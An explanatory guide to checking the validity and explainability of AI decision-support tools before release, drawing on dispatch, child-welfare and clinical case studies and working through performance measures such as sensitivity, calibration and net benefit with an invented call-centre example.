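# Explainability and validity checks for AI decision-support tools before deployment

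## What decision-support tools are and what is checked before release

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, warning or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Emergency call centres, clinics, child-welfare offices, police forces and advice charities all use or have tried such tools. Before release, someone has to establish that the tool is valid for its intended use, which the developer defines by stating the user, population, decision, setting and time available. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using the tool's output for that intended use. It is specific to each use, so evidence from hospital nurses using a risk score lends little support to police officers using the same score.

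### Three tools from three sectors

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has software that transcribes calls as they happen and estimates, every second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. When the probability passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore it, or send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the alert on live calls in 2018 and 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021).

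Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version combined more than 100 facts about each child into two scores from 1 to 20. One score estimated the risk that a court would place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the risk of a new report within two years if it did not. The call screener saw only the highest score among all the children on the report. A second version replaced the first in late 2018 and dropped the prediction of new reports.

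The third tool, AI Consult, runs on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. As an officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o, which returns written advice on diagnosis and treatment, with a green, yellow or red signal for how serious the problem is. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 16 clinics. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version, in which the officer had to press a button to use it and the fullest setting produced several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, gaps in the examination and treatments.

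### Forms of output

The form of a tool's output determines how much its user has to judge. A screener who sees a score, such as Allegheny's, must decide how high is high enough. If the tool gives a warning instead, its developers have already made that decision by choosing the threshold. A dispatcher who sees no warning may also take that as reassurance.

A ranked list orders cases against each other. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this type that two Swedish dispatch centres tried for use when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance came free. The screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. Ranking first means only that a patient scored higher than the others waiting, and that patient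 may be in no danger.

A recommendation names an action. Allegheny attaches one to some of its scores, in the form of a flag that makes investigation the default unless staff override it. Written advice, the usual output of a language model, is the hardest form of output to mark as right or wrong because it makes several claims at once. For example, *Building better frontline services*, a page from the British government's AI incubator, describes Medguard, a research system for checking prescriptions. In 277 cases that experts reviewed, Medguard detected all the known prescribing issues, but it both identified every relevant issue and recommended the correct action in only 46.9% of the cases.

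### Two kinds of expertise, and an invented example

A user can lack expertise in the task, in AI, or in both. Most doctors know a great deal about diagnosis and little about machine learning. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) uses Jenna Burrell's distinction between models that are opaque because the reader lacks technical skills and models that are opaque because they are complex. An engineer has less trouble with the first kind of opacity, but an engineer listening to an emergency call still could not tell whether a warning fitted the patient.

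For the checks before release, a user's expertise in the task matters more than their training in AI. A non-expert user is someone without specialist training in the task the tool advises on, whether a lay person or a professional from another field. Specialists can compare the output with their own judgment and notice a disagreement, but non-experts often have nothing to compare it with. AI training probably does not make up for this, since it does not fully protect even specialists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

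The Copenhagen dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, and the Kenyan officers had diplomas. The task is harder for users without clinical training, as in this invented example. Emergency call-takers with no such training have about 90 seconds to decide whether to pass a call to a nurse at once. A tool estimates the risk that the patient will need critical care within 24 hours and warns the call-taker when the risk is high. Of 1,000 calls, 50 involve a patient who will need that care. Call-takers who pass on too few calls leave someone in danger waiting, but passing on too many ties up the nurses and delays the next urgent caller.

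The call-taker tool is fictitious but realistic. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) used Swedish dispatch and ambulance records to build models that predict critical care, defined as admission to intensive care or death in hospital. Sweden also has both kinds of call, those a dispatcher handles alone and those handled with a nurse's support, and *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* set out to compare them.

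### Three separate questions

People who assess decision-support tools often confuse three questions: whether the output is right often enough for the intended use, whether the explanation accurately describes the model, and whether the user makes better decisions with the output and explanation. Each question needs its own evidence, because a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

How often a tool must be right depends on its use. In the invented example, a tool that never gave a warning would be right about 950 calls in 1,000 but would miss every patient who needed one. A validity check also needs a definition of "right". Allegheny's model predicts whether a judge will place a child in care, while the screener wants to know whether the child is in danger. The county's researchers therefore compared the scores with hospital records. Among children with the top score of 20, 0.65%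 had a hospital visit or admission for self-inflicted injury or suicide, against 0.03% of those with a score of 1, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. This is evidence of validity because the score rises with a harm that neither the county nor a court decides. It does not show whether screeners make better decisions when they see the score.

An accurate model may not improve its users' decisions. In Copenhagen, software flagged 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests across 169,049 emergency calls, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%, but the software also raised more false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues then showed dispatchers the alert in a random half of the suspected cases and suppressed it in the other half. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In 22 calls, the dispatcher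 did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

This trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The researchers had planned its size around a ten-point difference, but dispatchers were already at 90.5%, so a ten-point gain was impossible. However, other evidence also suggests little benefit. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to it 76%, and physicians without it 74%. That single trial used written cases and a model now several generations old, so the scores will have dated, but a better model would not by itself lead users to make full use of what it gets right.

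Decision-support tools sometimes improve decisions. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers sent the available ambulance to the sickest patient, or to one equally sick, in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it. However, Spangler and colleagues stopped recruiting early, and the result only just reached statistical significance. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, also included in Sánchez's review, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

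Whether a tool improves decisions can also depend on how improvement is measured. In Kenya, expert reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues found no significant fall in the number of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible. Users' own impressions are weaker evidence than either measure, because confidence can rise whether or not answers improve. *Building better frontline services* reports that Caddy, a language-model assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, doubled advisers' confidence in their answers in a randomised trial.

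The remaining item to check is the explanation, the information given with an output about why the tool produced it and how far the user can rely on it. Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For a complex model, developers often fit a second, simpler model that approximates the first around a single case, and explain the simpler model to the user. The approximation may be poor, which would reduce the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually determined the original model's output.

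A model's accuracy does not show whether an explanation is faithful to how the model works. Hildt discusses a study that used three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but the same explanation method marked partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have used different regions, or the method may have misdescribed some of the networks, and the accuracy figures are not enough to tell which.

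For example, suppose the invented call-taker tool correctly rates a call as high risk and displays "breathless" as the reason. When the developers delete the breathlessness from the record, the estimate does not change, but when they lower the patient's age, it drops. The displayed reason was therefore false. A call-taker who has just heard that the patient ran up the stairs will dismiss the correct warning, because the run seems to explain the breathlessness.

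No one has studied why dispatchers ignored the Copenhagen alerts. One possible reason is that the alerts came without explanations. Hildt cites a suggestion by Julia Amann and colleagues that adding them could raise trust and compliance. An obvious alternative is that more than four in five alerts were false. If explanations had only made them more compliant, dispatchers would also have sent more ambulances in response to false alerts.

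### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured both among ASHAs, community health workers in India, who saw a chatbot's answers in fairly clear-cut scenarios. The workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones.

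An agreement rate alone does not show whether staff rely on a tool too much or too little. Spanish police can overrule VioGén, a system that scores the risk of repeat violence by a partner, but they accept about 95% of its scores, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). In Allegheny, staff accepted 61% of the default flags for investigation, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A 95% acceptance rate would be reasonable if the scores were nearly always right. A judicial review of 98 killings gives some reason to doubt that they are, since 55 of the women had a score of negligible or low risk. But the review covered only killings, so it cannot establish the system's overall error rate.

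In the Kenyan trial, experts judged both the advice and the officers' response to it. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, the panel rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel considered their decision clinically justified in only 284. Most of the error seems to come from officers relying too little on the advice.

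Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no warning came. In the invented example, a call-taker hears a patient struggling to finish a sentence but sees no warning and leaves the call in the queue. Overreliance is broader and also includes following a wrong warning when the call-taker has no contrary information.

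Measures that make users more likely to accept a tool's correct advice can also make them more likely to accept its wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions first alone and then with a language model. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. Answers with citations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change. Still, a test that measured only how often physicians adopted correct advice would have shown the benefit of citations and missed the increase in physicians abandoning correct answers.

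### The order of the checks

The order below avoids wasted work. There is little point in explaining outputs that are too often wrong, or in testing how people use an explanation that misdescribes the model.

1. Define the intended use and the outcome the tool predicts.
2. Measure the tool's performance on past cases, including cases from another place or period, and then on live cases with the output hidden from the people who decide.
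3. Choose what the explanation will contain.
4. Check that the explanation is true of the model.
5. Test whether the intended users, in the time they really have, decide better with the tool than without it, and better with the explanation than with the output alone.
6. Decide whether to release the tool, and for which uses.

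## Defining the intended use and the outcome the tool predicts

In the first check, the developer writes an intended-use statement precise enough for a test to prove it wrong, and chooses the outcome the model will predict. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later because all accuracy figures are calculated assuming that both the statement and the outcome are right.

### An intended-use statement that a test could refute

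Suppose the developers of the invented call-taker tool describe it as "an AI assistant that helps emergency staff identify high-risk patients and make better decisions". That description is too vague for any result to contradict. If call-takers did no better with the tool, the developers could answer that nurses might. If it missed most strokes, they could point to the heart attacks it found. The table compares this wording with a version specific enough to test, using invented details throughout.

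| Element | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| User | Emergency staff | Call-takers without clinical training, after two hours of practice with the tool |
| Population | Patients | Adults in calls to this one centre |
| Decision | Identifying high-risk patients | Whether to pass the call to a nurse at once or leave it in the queue |
| Time available | Real time | 90 seconds |
| Outcome predicted | Risk | Admission to intensive care or death in hospital within 24 hours of the call |
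| Action at each output | Supports decisions | Warning: pass the call on at once. No warning: finish the standard questions and go by the answers |
| Excluded cases | None | Calls from someone who is not with the patient, and unconscious patients, whom call-takers already pass on |
| Comparison | None | The standard questions without the tool |
| Expected benefit | Better decisions | Per 1,000 calls, call-takers pass on at least 5 more of the 50 patients who need critical care, and at most 30 more calls in total |

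A tester can now reject the claim if call-takers using the tool pass on only two more of the patients in danger, or if they pass on 80 more calls in total.

Most calls will produce no warning, so the intended-use statement has to cover what the call-taker does when there is none. Before testing, the developers should also decide which patients the tool excludes. Otherwise they may see which patients it missed and decide that it was never meant for them.

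Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest also describing the decisions made before and after the one the tool supports. In child-welfare screening, a neighbour or relative first decides to report the family. If the screener opens an investigation, the next decision is whether to offer the family services. These decisions affect which cases reach the tool and which outcomes appear in its data. Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a checklist, because a list of steps to complete before release tends to presuppose that the tool will be released. An intended-use statement has the same weakness unless the developer is willing to drop the tool if the statement proves false.

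### Validity as an argument from evidence to use

The theory of validity comes from educational and psychological testing. Michael Kane, a theorist in that field, recommended treating validation as an argument: write out each step from the score to the decision, then look for evidence on the steps most open to doubt. For the call-taker tool, the steps might be:

1. The test calls cover the emergencies that call-takers meet.
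2. Patients with high estimates need critical care within 24 hours more often than patients with low ones.
3. Needing critical care within 24 hours is close to what the call-taker wants to know, which is whether the patient will come to harm by waiting.
4. Patients do better when call-takers act on the warnings than when they rely on the standard questions alone.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the kinds of validity that such an argument needs. Step 1 requires content validity, which means adequate coverage. Experienced nurses could list the emergencies that matter and check that the test calls include enough of each. Step 2 involves criterion validity, which is agreement with an outside standard measured at the same time or later. Allegheny provided this kind of evidence by comparing its scores with hospital records.

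Construct validity (step 3) is the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to capture. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as danger or need. A good measure of a construct should agree with other measures of it and differ from measures of other things. If the hypothetical tool's estimates varied almost entirely with the patient's age, it would be measuring age, even if older patients needed critical care more often.

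Consequential validity, in step 4, concerns what happens when people use the score, including the effect on patients who never trigger a warning. Some of these patients will wait longer while nurses deal with false alarms. Salaudeen and colleagues add external validity, which is whether results carry over to other settings.

Coston and colleagues follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating content, criteria and consequences as aspects of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues treat them as separate types of validity, but a developer needs the same evidence under either classification.

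The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It can probably solve textbook linear algebra questions too, but its Olympiad results are weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. In the call centre, "the estimate ranks our calls by risk of critical care" needs less support than "the tool recognises emergencies", so evidence too weak for the second claim may still support the first. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same framework, reduces it to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

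### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

A proxy is a recorded outcome that stands in for something the data do not contain. The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from the United States, where many health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. The industry estimates that these tools score about 200 million people a year.

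For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one such tool at a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They did not name the tool, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as Optum's ImpactPro.

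The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the tool only against costs, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found almost no racial bias.

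The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy, since it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

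The two results are consistent because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whichever reasons apply, an accurate prediction of costs will understate Black patients' needs.

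To estimate how many places a fairer selection would change, the researchers simulated one. They replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. This difference was hard to see in standard performance figures, because each model also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. A developer who compared the two models on costs would have preferred the total-cost model,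 which was more biased, because its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, a retrained version reduced the bias by 84%.

Doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, while selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall. Still, developers should not count on users to notice that a tool predicts the wrong thing.

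### Other faults that accuracy scores miss

Coston and colleagues suggest a way to find bad proxies early. The developer imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future, writes down what they would ask it, and compares that question with the outcomes in the data. The developer of a child-welfare screening tool would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The available data might instead record repeat reports to the hotline and removals from home. A neighbour may report a safe child a second time, and a child in danger may go unreported. Families of colour and poor families are also more likely to be reported again than other families at the same risk.

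A proxy may cover only part of what the user cares about. Screeners want to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect, so a model that predicts only one of them can score well and still give poor advice.

**Some outcomes exist for only some people.** A child-welfare agency removes children from home only after an investigation, so its data cannot show which uninvestigated children it would have removed. Similarly, lenders see defaults only among the applicants they approved. Coston and colleagues cite earlier research in which differences in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Adding more approved applicants to the data would not fix this, because they are not a random sample of everyone who applied.

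Past treatment can change the outcome a tool learns to predict. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had done well because hospitals more often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had used the prediction to withhold that treatment, it would have removed the reason for the low risk.

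The same thing could happen in the invented call centre. In 100 calls about chest pain, 20 patients would need critical care if they had to wait. Call-takers pass on 80 of the calls at once, and those patients are, on average, as ill as the rest. Quick treatment prevents half of the cases among them, so 8 need critical care instead of 16. Of the 20 patients who wait, 4 need it. The records therefore show 12 cases, and a model that predicts 12% will look perfectly calibrated, although the risk for patients who wait is 20%.

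Statisticians can sometimes estimate what would have happened under the other decision, but according to Coston and colleagues, they need data on every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A call centre is unlikely to have all of this data, because call-takers also respond to how a caller sounds. Developers may therefore be able to estimate only a range that probably contains the risk.

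**Labels that copy past decisions.** Sometimes the recorded outcome is a person's judgment. Facebook's suicide-prevention tool, another case Wang and colleagues list, was meant to predict suicide risk, but its target was whether someone had assessed the user as high-risk. A model trained and tested on such labels can repeat the assessors' mistakes and score well for doing so. It will also be marked wrong when it correctly detects something the assessors missed, such as disease in a scan that radiologists labelled healthy because none of them could recognise the signs.

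It is acceptable for a tool to copy people's decisions when that is its intended use. If the call centre wanted to give call-takers a nurse's likely opinion when no nurse was free, nurses' past decisions would be the right label. The developers could claim that the tool agrees with nurses, but they would need other evidence to claim that it recognises danger.

Training data can include inputs that do not exist yet when the tool is used, because databases usually store a case as it stood when someone closed it. The invented centre's records might include the nurse's notes, the final priority code and the oxygen level that an ambulance crew measured. A model with access to all three would probably predict critical care very well, but it would have none of them in the first 90 seconds of a call. Developers can check when each input first enters the record and remove any that arrives after the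 decision. For the remaining inputs, they need the values recorded at the time of the decision, since staff may correct an age or address later.

### Whether better prediction can justify the use

A tool with none of these faults could still be a poor basis for a decision. Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight consequential ones in detail. The eight include Allegheny's score and COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear.

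Their most important objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not help if the student is leaving because they are moving to another city. A court that sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Better predictions would not solve either problem, because the college needs to know which students would stay if it helped them, and the court needs to know how bail affects defendants.

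Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like this and that they found none in their analysis. With the hospital tool, for example, health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care, and even a perfect measure of illness would leave that assumption untested.

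Wang and colleagues have six further objections. Two of them, bad proxies and training data that do not match the people the tool will assess, are faults a developer can at least look for. The others are harder to remove:

- **Limits to prediction.** Some social outcomes depend on events that no database could contain, such as a crime on the spur of the moment.
- **Differences between groups.** If an outcome is more common in one group than another, a calibrated score cannot in general give both groups the same rate of false alarms.
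- **Appeals.** People need explanations and a way to correct errors, and providing these uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.
- **Gaming.** People change their behaviour to suit the score. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the proposal weakened the incentive to look after them.

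"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that tools that make decisions about people by predicting their future outcomes are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify each one. The argument is strongest when a public body imposes serious burdens on people who cannot go elsewhere, and much weaker when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

This evidence better supports putting the burden of proof on those who want to use such tools than banning the tools. Wang and colleagues chose the eight tools for their importance, did the assessments themselves, and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for many of their objections. They also accept that their criticisms are weaker when a person treats the score as one factor among several, as users of a decision-support tool should.

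Defenders of these tools usually reply that the tools should be compared with unaided human judgment, which can be inconsistent, biased and slow, and that a tool that makes many mistakes is worth having if people make more. Psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas since Paul Meehl's review in 1954, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Dressel and Farid found COMPAS no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. The participants were not judges, so the study does not show whether COMPAS predicts better than a court would. Software compared better with people in Copenhagen, where it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, though with more false alarms. But the relevant comparison is between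 staff with the tool and staff without it, and there the alert made little difference.

Comparing people with a model can also be unfair to the people if the label is poor. A screener who investigates because a child is in immediate danger may be doing the job well, but if the label is removal from home within two years, the decision counts as a mistake when the child is not removed in that time.

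AI tools also have alternatives other than unaided judgment. Wang and colleagues note that, across a range of tasks, formulas simple enough to work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. Courts could help defendants attend their hearings instead of predicting who will miss them. An institution with scarce places, such as a university, could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

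Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would either share its faults or cause other serious harm. Both sides therefore rely on comparing the tool with its alternatives, and they still disagree only about who has to make that comparison. Before release, the developer should make it, because the developer has the data and is asking others to accept the risk. Delay does harm if the tool would have saved lives, but nobody can know whether it would have without making the comparison.

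The invented call-taker tool has a better case than COMPAS because critical illness over the next 24 hours depends mostly on the patient's body, and a nurse can often do something about it. However, the patients at highest risk may not be those who gain most from a quick transfer. Someone in the last days of a terminal illness may be very likely to die in hospital but gain little from speaking to a nurse sooner, while someone with a severe allergic reaction could gain a great deal. The developers should therefore record which patients a nurse was able to help. They should also test a rule that call-takers can remember, such as passing on anyone who cannot finish a sentence. If the rule finds as many of those patients as the model does, with no more false alarms, the centre does not need the model.

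## Measuring performance on past cases and on live data

Once the intended use and the outcome are settled, the developer can measure how often the tool is right. The developer starts with past cases because testing on them is inexpensive and no patient's care depends on the result.

### Keeping the test separate from the model

Before testing, developers lock the model, meaning nobody changes it until the test ends. The lock has to cover the warning threshold and the code that prepares the inputs, because changing either can change which calls produce a warning. Developers who adjust the threshold after seeing the results have used the test cases to build the tool, so they need new cases to test it.

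A model usually performs best on the cases it learned from, so *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on that result alone. In internal validation, developers test the model on original cases they held back, or repeatedly rebuild it on one part of the data and test it on the rest. This can show that the model learned more than the quirks of individual cases, but the test cases still come from the same call centre, with the same staff and record system. External validation tests the model on cases from a place or period not used to build it.

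Either test is invalid if information from the development data gets into the evaluation, which is known as data leakage. The model then looks better than it is because its training data included some of the answers. Suppose families often ring the invented call centre twice about the same patient, and the developers split the calls at random. Of the 50 critical calls in the test set, 20 are second calls about patients whose first call was in the training data. The model identifies 19 of those 20 but only 21 of the other 30. The developers report a sensitivity of 80%, but it is 70% for patients who were not in the training data.

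Splitting the data by patient would have prevented this. Splitting by date as well, so that every test call is later than every training call, comes closer to how the centre will use the tool. Leakage can also happen during data preparation. If developers choose the model's inputs using all the calls and only then set some aside for testing, the test calls have influenced the model. If they use a method that rebuilds the model many times, they have to repeat every step each time, including the choice of inputs.

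Because critical calls are rare, some developers may also train the model on equal numbers of critical and non-critical calls, so that it has more critical ones to learn from. Testing it on such a mix is a mistake. In a test set of 50 critical and 50 non-critical calls, a tool that finds 80% of critical calls and wrongly warns on 10% of the rest would give 40 true and 5 false warnings, so 89% of its warnings would be right. In the centre's real calls, about 30% would be right.

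### Warnings that are right and patients who are missed

The 30% comes from the invented example's 1,000 calls, of which 50 are critical. The tool warns the call-taker when its estimate reaches 10%.

| | Critical | Not critical | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All calls | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come straight from this table.

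| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of critical calls that get a warning | true warnings ÷ all critical calls | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Specificity: share of non-critical calls that get no warning | correct silences ÷ all non-critical calls | 855 ÷ 950 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value: share of warnings that are right | true warnings ÷ all warnings | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |
| Negative predictive value: share of silences that are right | correct silences ÷ all calls without a warning | 855 ÷ 865 = 98.8% |

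The negative predictive value is high partly because 95% of calls are not critical. A patient's risk is 1.2% when the tool gives no warning, compared with 5% across all calls.

A call-taker who sees a warning needs to know the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common critical calls are. Suppose a second service, where only 2% of calls are critical, buys the same tool and gets the same sensitivity and specificity. Of 1,000 calls there, 20 are critical and the tool finds 16. It also gives 98 false warnings, so only 14% of its warnings are right. Staff there would have good reason to trust a warning less than staff at the first service do, although the tool ranks patients equally well in both places.

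### Ranking and calibration

Sensitivity and specificity describe performance at one threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c statistic, measures discrimination across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen critical call a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-critical call.

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

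The 1,000 calls contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the model ranks 40,375 of them correctly and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.85. Random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUC uses only the order of the estimates. If the developers accidentally halved every estimate, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient whose estimate fell from 18% to 9% would no longer trigger a warning. The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends adding sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds that matter in practice.

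Halving the estimates would change their calibration, which is the agreement between estimated and observed frequencies. The most basic check of calibration divides the number of critical calls observed by the number expected, which is the sum of all the estimates. If the model's estimates average 4% in the second service, the expected number is 40 in 1,000 calls. If only 20 of those calls are critical, the ratio is 0.5 and the estimates are, on average, twice as high as they should be.

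A model can pass that check and still be wrong at both ends, with high estimates too high and low ones too low. Statisticians look for this by fitting a line on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

log-odds of the observed risk = a + b × log-odds of the estimate

Here b is the calibration slope. Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with an estimated risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and patients with an estimated risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. A slope below 1 often means that the model learned accidental patterns in its training data. A calibration plot of observed risk against estimated risk shows where the errors are. Errors near the warning threshold matter most because they change what the call-taker sees.

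### Net benefit

None of these measures settles whether 40 patients found are worth 95 false warnings. Net benefit does, once the call centre has said how it weighs the two:

Net benefit = true warnings ÷ N − (false warnings ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

N is the number of calls, and p is the lowest risk at which the centre would pass a call to a nurse. Setting p at 10% means accepting nine unnecessary transfers to get one patient in danger to a nurse at once, so each false warning counts one-ninth as much as a true one.

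For the invented tool, net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 9 = 0.029, equivalent to finding 29 patients per 1,000 calls with no false warnings. Transferring every call would find all 50 patients but cause 950 unnecessary transfers, for a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.950 ÷ 9 = −0.056. Transferring no calls has a net benefit of zero. In the second service, the tool's net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098 ÷ 9 = 0.005, only slightly better than transferring no calls.

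Comparing the tool with current practice is more useful. Suppose the standard questions find 33 of the 50 patients and cause 80 unnecessary transfers, for a net benefit of 0.024. The tool finds 7 more patients with 22 more transfers in total, so its net benefit is about 0.005 higher. The smallest improvement that the intended-use statement allows, 5 more patients with 30 more transfers, would raise net benefit by 0.002.

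The answer depends on p, and choosing p is a value judgment. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend choosing the threshold with clinical experts and patient groups. A centre with very few nurses might accept only two unnecessary transfers for each patient found. Each false warning would then count half as much as a true one, and the same 135 warnings would have a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 2 = −0.0075. That centre should raise the warning threshold or not use the tool. Net benefit also assumes that staff follow every warning and transfer nobody else, which rarely happens.

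*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures for yes-or-no outcomes against two criteria. First, the correct probabilities should be expected to give the best score, so that a model cannot gain by misstating its estimates. Second, the measure should either be purely statistical or, if it concerns decisions, properly account for how serious each kind of error is. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and only F1, which is popular in machine learning, meets neither. In the call-taker example, F1 is 2 × 40 ÷ (2 × 40 + 95 + 10) = 0.43. This formula gives a missed patient and an unnecessary transfer equal weight, though this centre considers the missed patient nine times worse.

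### How many cases a validation needs

With 50 critical calls, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 69% to 91%. With 400 critical calls, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%. The number of non-critical calls does not affect this calculation, so a developer who advertises a test on "10,000 cases" should also report how many had the outcome.

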